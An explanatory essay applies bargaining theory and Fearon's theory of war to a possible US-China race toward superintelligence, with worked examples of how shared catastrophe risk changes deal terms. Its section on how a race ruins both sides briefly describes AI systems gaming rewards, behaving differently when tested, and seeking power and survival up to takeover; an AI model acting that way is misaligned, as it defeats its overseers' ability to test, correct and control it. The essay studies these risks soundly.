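# Shared Catastrophe Risk and Bargaining over the Long-Term Future

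## Bargaining, the no-agreement outcome and the AI transition

Suppose two states are close to building AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. They can agree beforehand how to share what the technology makes possible, or each can try to get there first and take everything. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies what parties could divide, what each would get if talks failed, and which division they are likely to reach. Failure is unusual in this case because a race may end in a war or an AI that nobody controls, and either could ruin the winner along with the loser. Writers on conflict and AI policy draw quite different conclusions from that shared danger.

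The parties to such a bargain are usually assumed to be the United States and China. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a deal in which the two agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which would otherwise prevail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.) In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers recommend, the American and Chinese governments instead delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the level of AGI, from 2030 to 2040. The parties could also jointly build one AI system to act for all of them. They would then have to decide how much weight it gives to each, a problem that Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters*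 (2017) treats mathematically.

Actual diplomacy is much more modest, and none of the agreements described here divides up the long-term future. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Despite its name, the dialogue concerns the risks and benefits of AI in general, which Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to call "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen in November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay in the loop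 on major military AI decisions, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What the parties would be dividing

The argument that a race has high stakes rests on the idea that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The race would matter less if the winner gained only a few years of strong exports.

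One route to such a lead is military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for it. First, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. Second, it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. It is uncertain whether any AI could undermine deterrence in this way. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

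The other route is economic and needs no aggression. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) observes that once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the largest economy or trading bloc pulls away from the rest. The essay is openly speculative, and its author finds fairly convincing the objection that laggards can copy what the leader had to invent. A leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop them.

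A country might make its economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country accounts for 90 per cent of world output when harvesting the rest becomes feasible, and claims the same share of the solar system's resources. It would keep that share even if other countries later caught up in technology. It is much less clear that a country with 60 per cent of output could seize nearly everything. First movers may have an advantage in space, but rivals who saw the grab coming would have strong reason to resist it. Even a proportional claim, though, would give the leader a very long-lasting advantage.

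### How a race could ruin both sides

In this literature, a race is a competition to build or deploy advanced AI first, in which the competitors sacrifice some safety for speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the premise that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Racing leaves less time for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It also draws money and people away from that research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the racing states to work on the problem together.

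Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Such goals can arise in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so that behaviour is weak evidence of what a system will do after release. Testing is of limited help, because the leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A superintelligent system could destroy people without malice, as a by-product of seeking power, resources and its own survival, which are useful for almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues do not treat this outcome as certain, and cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers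 saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premise that losing control of a superintelligence could ruin the winner too. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces must accept that the same system, out of control, could defeat the state that built it. The argument does not address how likely loss of control is, and the value of racing depends heavily on that likelihood.

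AI development could also lead to war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a motive to strike the rival's data centres and chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman think it might launch a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, and gamble that it would not escalate. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two countries could fight anyway over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A takeover by misaligned AI and a nuclear war are both shared catastrophes, outcomes that ruin all parties, whoever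 caused them.

Such a race may not have begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could bring one about. The possibility of a race is enough for bargaining theory, which requires only an account of what would happen without a deal.

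### The parts of a bargaining problem

The modern theory of bargaining begins with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two individuals who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He represented their preferences as utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes a party likes better. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A race is a gamble among victory, defeat and ruin, so its value to each side can be expressed as a single number.

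The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the parties expect if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any party can bring about disagreement alone, while every other outcome needs everybody's consent. No party therefore has to accept less than its disagreement payoff. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to no agreement. The surplus is the total value that an agreement saves or creates compared with no agreement.

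In an example with invented numbers, two parties bargain over 100 units of future resources, and each values every unit equally, so its utility is linear. Without a deal, the first party expects 30 units and the second expects 10. A race could produce these figures if the first party had a 30 per cent chance of taking everything, the second had a 10 per cent chance, and there was a 60 per cent chance of a catastrophe that left both with nothing. The first party will accept anything above 30 and the second anything above 10, so a deal can give the first party more than 30 but less than 90 units. The surplus is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 units. With these odds, it equals the value that the race would destroy on average.

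A bargaining surplus can exist even without a risk of catastrophe. In Forethought's example, two powers have even chances of winning a race that leaves the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the race. Both prefer any division that gives each more than 100 units to the race, so either side's share can lie between 1 and 99 per cent. The surplus is the 9,800 units left after each receives 100. It comes entirely from the powers' dislike of gambling for everything, and the model has no outcome in which both lose.

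### Nash's solution

A bargaining range usually contains a great many divisions. To choose among them Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, now known as axioms, and proved that only one outcome meets them all. In plain words they are:

- The parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal would make both of them better off.
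- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- If some options disappear but the deal the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.
- The outcome does not depend on the units in which anyone measures either party's utility.

Nash numbered only the first three of these as assumptions about the bargain and made the fourth part of his account of utility. Kıbrıs, like other modern writers, lists the fourth as a separate axiom.

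The only outcome that fits is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the shares are x₁ and x₂ and the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, it maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). In the 100-unit example, the first party's gain is x − 30 and the second's is (100 − x) − 10, or 90 − x. The two gains always add up to 60, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each party gains 30, so the first ends with 60 units and the second with 40. The product is 900, compared with 800 for a fifty-fifty split, which would give gains of 20 and 40. When utilities are linear, each side always gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

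For the proof, we can measure utility in units that make each party's gain exactly 1 at the deal with the largest product. No available deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the first one would yield a product above 1, the maximum. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the two gains never add up to more than 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only the point where each party gains 1. That point is also one of the available deals, so by the third condition the parties still choose it when only those deals are possible.

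### How far the benchmark reaches

Nash acknowledged that his model idealises bargainers as highly rational, equal in skill, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Rival governments do not reliably meet any of these conditions. He also considered only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. The AI case differs most from his on this point, because a state that races to develop AI imposes risks on its rival whether or not the rival agrees. The outcome without a deal therefore depends partly on what each side chooses to do.

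The solution also depends on attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over the tariff the candidate will charge on imports from the Union, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every step of the tariff matters equally to each side, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to one third.

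The solution depends on which axioms are assumed. Dropping the symmetry condition allows weights for unequal bargaining power. If the first party in the 100-unit example had twice the power of the second, it would take 40 of the 60 surplus units and end with 70. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of axioms also leads to a unique solution, which takes into account the most each party could hope for. This solution agrees with Nash's in the 100-unit example but gives a different tariff for the risk-averse candidate, about 0.38.

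Real parties may also fail to reach an agreement. DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, counts diplomacy between national AGI projects and talks on norms for space settlement as bargaining. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, parties can lock in incompatible demands, and each then gets only its outside option. If the first party insists on 60 units and the second on 50, each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they come to 110, more than is available, and the parties are left with 30 and 10. Nash's division is best used as a benchmark for measuring how a change in the disagreement point would shift the terms between evenly matched bargainers.

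### Where opinions divide

One view is that danger helps agreement. Katzke and Futerman hold that states that understood the perils of a race would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they believed others would. A second view is that danger does not secure agreement, however much both sides stand to lose. Fearon's theory of war explains how rational governments can end up fighting even when a deal would have left both better off. The bleakest view is that danger favors the party willing to run the larger risk. That party can turn to brinkmanship, seeking concessions by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster neither side wants, and may gain more than Nash's division would give it.

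## The case that shared danger makes a settlement easier

A government that receives an offer has to compare it with what it expects from a race. If the race might end in a war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, racing is worth less to everyone, including the state in the lead, and terms that a government would otherwise have refused become acceptable. People who make this argument think that even a state concerned only with its own security and prosperity should want to settle.

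### The racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These people assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and ask what follows.

A state could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of attack only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals have not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no need to race them. The second is that it keeps its work secret, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal a project of this size, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The third is that its rivals think their own chances of winning are too good to risk an attack, but then the contest is close and the leader has no spare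 time for safety. Successful espionage would also let rivals keep up, while failed espionage would give them more reason to attack.

The sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires makes the prize large, but it also makes losing control of the system more likely. It leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on a far more capable one.

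Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to defend liberal democracy could lose it at home. This is a weaker reason for governments to settle than the other two. Losing democracy would be a disaster for most citizens, but the small group in control would benefit greatly, and leaders who expected to belong to that group might not see the loss as a drawback.

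Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the case by adding up separate risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- a takeover by misaligned AGI
- the use of obedient AGI by a group that wants to dominate the world
- a preventive war
- a run of disruptions that ends in social collapse
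- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, each of which does what its users want

These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to address the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign them no probabilities, but small risks add up. For example, five independent risks of 5 per cent each would make a catastrophe about 23 per cent likely.

They also argue that racing makes these risks harder to reduce. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. Advocates of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit, but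 several of the five dangers call for legislation, public debate and treaties, which better AI can speed up only to a limited extent.

### Why restraint could be stable

Advocates of racing often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that fit this dilemma and revise them in three steps. The figures show one side's payoff in each case.

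| | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers to focus on the ranking of the outcomes and put little weight on the numbers. By the last row the situation becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. Katzke and Futerman reach the same structure with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone.

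The second row of the table shows a gap in the simple argument. Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma, because a state can still get 4 instead of 3 by racing alone. Danger removes that temptation only if it also threatens a state that races alone. Loss of control does threaten such a state, at least if it builds superintelligence before it knows how to control it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone for a different reason, which is that they doubt the winner could dominate. They then raise the payoff from mutual restraint. Someone who is confident that a lone developer could build superintelligence safely and dominate with it has no reason to accept either change.

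If the situation is a trust dilemma, a state does better to hold back only when it is confident enough that its rival will too. Suppose it thinks its rival will hold back with probability t. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, restraint is worth 10t to it, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Restraint is therefore better if t exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. With the final payoffs in the table, t has to exceed one third. Both thresholds depend on invented numbers, but they illustrate why Katzke and Futerman think far from perfect inspections could still support an agreement. The parties need less trust when they prefer mutual restraint to a race more strongly.

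Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state races despite a danger to all humanity. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than an uncontrolled superintelligence, so it goes ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton would have objected that even slavery under the Nazis was preferable to a chance of ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not require states to share his view. A treaty that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the American decision.

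Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not take a position on the harder question of what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

Both papers use symmetrical payoffs, so mutual restraint is worth the same to each side. In practice, a state that is well ahead gives up more by stopping than one that is far behind, and it may want something in return. The parties could, for example, offer each other a guaranteed share of the future.

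### Compromise before there is a winner

The idea of settling an AI race by dividing what the winner would have taken is older than either paper. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at nothing, the race is worth an expected 50 to each. A compromise might keep the large animals and the variety of species that matter most to the ecologists, and reduce suffering elsewhere. If each side considers this 60 per cent as good as victory, both get 60 for certain.

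Tomasik also applies Nash's solution to a version in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. With an assumed curve of possible compromises, the ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34. Compared with the race, the weaker side gains 14 and the stronger side gains 8.

In these examples, the two movements gain from a settlement even without a common disaster to avoid, because they care about somewhat different things and each can give up what it values least. Tomasik notes in a footnote that this gain disappears when the two sides' aims are completely incompatible and neither side minds risk. Suppose one party wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning, while the other wants only staples and has a one-third chance. Both are then indifferent between racing and splitting the resources two to one. Shared danger matters most in this case,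 because a race that might destroy everything gives even these two parties a reason to settle.

Some parties would prefer to gamble. Tomasik considers an agent for whom the value of resources rises with their square, so that half of everything is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. At even odds, such an agent would rather race than accept a guaranteed half, unless the chance of ruin exceeded 50 per cent. But two such agents could toss a coin for everything instead of racing, which would give them the same odds without the danger, provided the loser could be relied on to accept the result. Tomasik thinks that agents of this kind are rare.

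Bostrom made a related case for early cooperation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his discussion, he thinks it is good to start cooperating while nobody knows who will benefit most, although it is hard to interest people in a project before they see its importance. He also suggests that sharing may be easier than it looks, because extra wealth usually matters less to people the more they already have. This could become less true if future wealth could buy people more time to enjoy it.

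In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) count a reckless race among the global coordination failures that could prove catastrophic. They group avoiding such failures with other policies that protect or enlarge "the pie". But one remedy they mention is to favour forms of development that give a single actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Shared danger is a reason to end a race, but one power's victory could also end it, so the argument for a settlement requires that neither side can expect to gain that advantage safely.

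### How danger changes the terms

These writers say little about how danger would change each side's share. A small model, which is not taken from any of them, makes the effect easier to see. Call the stronger party A and the weaker party B, and let the resources they could divide add up to 1. A race ends in ruin with probability q. If it does not, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Losing the race is worth 0, and ruin is worse than losing by an amount K, which is the same for both. Each party values every unit of resources equally. Without a deal, they can expect:

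- A: (1 − q)p − qK
- B: (1 − q)(1 − p) − qK

These payoffs add up to 1 − q − 2qK. A deal that prevents the race preserves the full value of 1, so the surplus is **q(1 + 2K)**. The surplus is zero when there is no danger, as in Tomasik's case of paperclips and staples, and it grows with the probability and severity of ruin. If K is 0, ruin is no worse than losing, and a 30 per cent danger creates a surplus of 0.3. If K is 1, ruin is as far below losing as winning is above it, and the same danger creates a surplus of 0.9.

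Under Nash's solution, each party receives its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus, so A receives (1 − q)p + q/2. As q rises from zero, A's share moves from p, its probability of winning, towards one half.

Suppose that A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race that does not end in ruin, and that K is 0. Without danger, A would get 0.80 and B would get 0.20, with or without a deal. With a 30 per cent chance of ruin, the race is worth 0.56 to A and 0.14 to B. Any division that gives A between 0.56 and 0.86 is better for both than racing, and Nash's solution gives A 0.71. That is more than the 0.56 A could expect from the race, but less than the 0.80 it could have demanded if the race had been safe.

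A's share falls because A has more to lose. The danger takes away 30 per cent of each side's prospects, so A loses 0.24 and B only 0.06. The extra harm K doesn't affect the split, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount. (If one side dreads ruin less than the other, the terms shift in its favour, which is where the opposing case starts.) But K does widen the range of acceptable deals. A would accept an even split only if the danger exceeded 37.5 per cent when K is 0, but a danger of about 17 per cent is enough when K is 1.

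A race that uses up resources but carries no risk of ruin has a different effect. Suppose it reduces each side's payoff by a fixed 0.1. A can then expect 0.7 and B can expect 0.1, so A's share in a deal could lie anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. Nash's solution gives A 0.8, the same share as if the race used no resources. Equal fixed losses create a range of deals that both sides prefer to racing, but they don't change the terms of Nash's solution. Tomasik, drawing on Fearon, puts the natural settlement at roughly each side's probability of winning. That rule fits a contest that uses up resources and is certain to have a winner, but it gives the stronger side too much when the contest might leave no winner.

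### When both sides dislike gambling

So far the parties have cared only about the average amount they can expect. In Forethought's example, the two powers also dislike risk. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each power's utility is logarithmic, rising by 1 with every tenfold increase in resources, so victory has a utility of 4 and defeat has a utility of 0.

At even odds, 98 per cent of the resources are surplus. The surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, because a power that is nearly sure to win has little risk to avoid by settling. With a 95 per cent chance of victory, the stronger power demands at least 6,310 units and the weaker one would accept fewer than 2, which leaves a surplus of about 37 per cent. Both powers would accept an even split of 5,000 units each as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

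The calculation below extends the example by adding a probability q that the race ends in ruin and leaves each power with 1 unit. Forethought does not make this extension. A power with a probability p of winning if the race avoids ruin then has an expected utility of 4p(1 − q), so it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p(1 − q)) units. The table shows the surplus as a percentage of total resources.

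| Stronger side's odds if there is no ruin | No danger (Forethought) | 10% danger of ruin | 25% danger of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| 90% | 60.2 | 82.6 | 95.0 |
| 95% | 36.9 | 73.7 | 92.9 |
| 99% | 8.8 | 63.3 | 90.7 |

Shared danger makes a great difference when one side is far ahead, but adds almost nothing at even odds, because the fear of losing already gives both powers ample reason to settle. If the stronger power has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers its expected utility from 3.8 to 2.85. Each point of utility represents a tenfold change in units, so the smallest guarantee it will accept drops from 6,310 units to 708.

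Shared danger also changes the likely terms. At the same odds, Nash's solution gives the stronger power about 94 per cent of the resources when there is no danger and about 76 per cent when the danger is 25 per cent. If the parties did not mind risk, the stronger power's share would fall only from 95 to 84 per cent. Once the danger exceeds about 7.5 per cent, both powers prefer an even split to a race, whatever their odds of winning, because even a power that is certain to win if the race avoids ruin would rather have 5,000 units for sure.

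These results depend heavily on how the powers value very large amounts of resources. Logarithmic utility implies that going from 5,000 units to 10,000 matters no more than going from 1 to 2. A government that wants to fill as much of space as possible with its own kind of society might disagree, and would then behave more like the risk-neutral parties above. On the other hand, treating ruin as no worse than defeat favours racing. If ruin left a power with nothing at all, logarithmic utility would make it infinitely bad, and no chance of victory could justify even the slightest risk of it. That is an artefact of the formula, but it shows how strongly the results depend on how the worst outcomes are valued. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, and say that their payoffs leave this out.

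### What the argument takes for granted

In these calculations both parties agree on the odds of victory and on the danger, but they do not have to agree perfectly. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, while B puts its own at 40 per cent. Without danger, they would together demand 1.2 times the available resources, so no division could satisfy both. If both also expect a 30 per cent chance of ruin that is no worse than losing, A's minimum falls to 0.56 of the resources and B's to 0.28, which leaves 0.16 to share. Shared danger can therefore make up for some overconfidence, but only if both parties believe the danger is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's hopes for cooperation likewise depend on the leading nations coming to understand the risks of a race.

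The argument also assumes that the deal will hold. A guaranteed share has its full value only if the party that later pulls ahead still hands it over. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break its word, and that damage to its reputation or economic sanctions would hardly deter it. The parties also could not leave this problem to an aligned superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives agreements to share power after AGI as an example of a solution that cannot wait for one.

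Finally, the deal has to remove the danger, and dividing resources does not do this by itself. Two governments could sign a treaty on their shares of the solar system and go on building superintelligence as recklessly as before. If a danger r remains after the deal, the surplus falls from q(1 + 2K) to (q − r)(1 + 2K). In the example with p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and K = 0, a deal that reduces the danger to 10 per cent creates a surplus of 0.2 instead of 0.3, and Nash's solution gives A about 73 per cent of whatever survives. If the danger stays at 30 per cent, there is no surplus, and A has no reason to accept less than 80 per cent.

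*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Katzke and Futerman also argue for restraint and do not propose a division of the future. Such a halt could provide much of the safety that the calculations depend on. But if it did not settle each side's eventual share of the future, each would still have reason to prepare for a race when the halt ended.

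## Why costly conflict does not guarantee agreement

Shared danger gives both sides a reason to settle. So does the prospect of ordinary war, which kills people and destroys property that the two sides could have divided, yet states still fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why governments that understand the harm war does do not agree beforehand to roughly the outcome it would produce. The obstacles it identifies also apply to a race between AI powers, and shared danger does more to reduce some of them than others.

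### The range that fighting opens up

In Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war's costs would be cA for A and cB for B. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer a division to war if it gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB, so the bargaining range has a width of cA + cB unless the limits of 0 and 1 narrow it.

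A shared catastrophe fits the same scheme, because the surplus from avoiding a race, q(1 + 2K), is the sum of the two sides' expected losses.

If there is a true probability that each side would win, neither state likes to gamble, and the states can divide the stake finely, then some settlement would give both more than they expect from a costly war. Showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost by fighting therefore does not explain why they fought. Fearon finds the same gap in explanations based on the lack of a world government or the growing strength of a rival. A good explanation has to identify what kept the two sides from making a deal.

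### What each side hides

A government has private information about its armed forces and its willingness to fight, which can lead a rival to demand too much. But private information alone cannot explain a war, because the two sides could share it. They don't, since each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or resolve.

Suppose B announces how determined it is before A makes a demand. If A asked for less from a B that sounded determined, every B would sound determined, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in his model such announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not pick its demand at random. To convince A, B has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leader's reputation. These actions can make war more likely.

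In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. In 1904 Russia did not know how strong Japan was. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because Russia would not have believed a boast about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

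A government with a secret lead in AI would be in much the same position as Japan, because revealing evidence of the lead could help a rival copy or sabotage its work. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two governments assessing each other's AI would face the same difficulty.

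The historical evidence is better for hidden resolve than for hidden strength. If hidden strength often mattered, rational leaders would lower their estimate of their chance of winning when an opponent stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders doing this, although they often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secret information.

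### How much to demand from an opponent with unknown costs

This example uses Fearon's model with invented numbers. A and B agree on A's chance of winning, p, but only B knows B's cost of conflict. A thinks any cost between 0 and C is equally likely. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

If A demands a share of p + z, B fights when its cost is below z, which has a probability of z/C. A can then expect

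(z/C)(p − cA) + (1 − z/C)(p + z).

A larger demand gives A more if B accepts, but makes B less likely to accept. A does best when z = (C − cA)/2, so the chance of conflict is (1 − cA/C)/2. For example, if A's cost is 0.1 and B's could be anything up to 0.2, A demands 0.05 more than p and the chance of conflict is 25 per cent.

The table shows what happens when conflict becomes more costly in different ways.

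| Change | A's cost | B's possible costs | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | p + 0.05 | 25% |
| All costs double | 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 | p + 0.10 | 25% |
| Both sides face a known extra loss of 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | p + 0.05 | 0% |
| A's cost rises by 0.05 and the range of B's costs doubles | 0.15 | 0 to 0.40 | p + 0.125 | 31% |

Doubling all the costs of conflict does not make it less likely, because A responds by demanding more. Each conflict is then twice as destructive, so the expected damage doubles.

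A known loss of k for each side has a different effect. As k rises, A's best demand stays the same until conflict becomes impossible, but every possible B becomes more reluctant to fight. The chance of conflict falls to (1 − (cA + 2k)/C)/2, which is 12.5 per cent when k is 0.025 and zero when k is 0.05. If k rises further, A raises its demand by the same amount and B still accepts. The known loss reduces the chance of conflict because it rules out a B that would lose almost nothing by fighting.

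In the last row, the danger also makes A less sure how much B wants to avoid conflict. A knows that conflict has become worse for itself, but B may fear the new danger a great deal or hardly at all. A gambles that B fears it a great deal and makes an offer that B will reject if it does not, so conflict becomes more likely than it was before the danger arose.

Shared danger does the most to help two governments agree when both know roughly how much each stands to lose. A risk of AI takeover, for example, would do less to prevent a race if neither government could tell how seriously the other took it.

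### Could a better procedure guarantee peace?

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked whether any procedure, including long negotiations, mediation and arbitration, could do better than a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. They used mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies which outcomes any set of rules could produce.

The argument depends on the revelation principle, which says that the parties could reach any outcome of a complicated procedure through a simple one in which each reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

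When the parties know the odds of victory and only their costs are private, some procedure can always prevent conflict. An arbitrator could propose giving A a share of p. Both sides would accept, since neither can do better by fighting, whatever its costs. In the illustration above, this would reduce the chance of conflict from 25 per cent to zero.

But A might refuse arbitration. If A has the stronger negotiating position and can make a final demand, it expects about p + 0.013, slightly more than the arbitrator would give it. A may therefore prefer to risk conflict. B's expected loss compared with arbitration is about 0.044, which exceeds A's gain by about 0.031, the expected damage from conflict.

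Fey and Ramsay also prove that under any arrangement that always keeps the peace, a determined state can expect no better terms than a timid one. If determined states did get better terms, timid ones would imitate them, and only a risk of war can discourage that.

Private information about strength is a harder problem. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example. A is equally likely to be strong, with a three-quarters chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-quarter chance, and B cannot tell which. A deal that is sure to prevent war must give a strong A at least three quarters of the stake, less its cost of fighting. A weak A can pretend to be strong, so it must get the same. That leaves B with at most a quarter plus A's cost, but B could expect half, less its own cost, from a war.

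Peace can be guaranteed here only if the two sides' costs of war add up to at least a quarter of the stake. This is an instance of Fey and Ramsay's general threshold, which is A's chance of winning when A is as strong as it could be, minus A's chance when B is as strong as it could be, each averaged over the other side's possible strengths. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the total cost of war is at least the threshold.

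Jackson and Morelli's example gives the clearest support in Fearon's tradition for the idea that danger helps agreement. A known 20 per cent chance of ruin would be enough to make agreement possible, even if conflict did no other damage. The strong A could then expect 0.6 from conflict and B could expect 0.4, so a split of 60 to 40 would satisfy both.

The guarantee requires that both sides know the costs, that their privately known strengths be independent, and that either side be free to reject a settlement and fight. More importantly, the theorem shows only that some bargaining procedure ensures agreement, and the parties may be using a different one. For example, if one side makes a single final offer and the other's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere in a certain range, total costs must reach twice the threshold to eliminate the risk of war.

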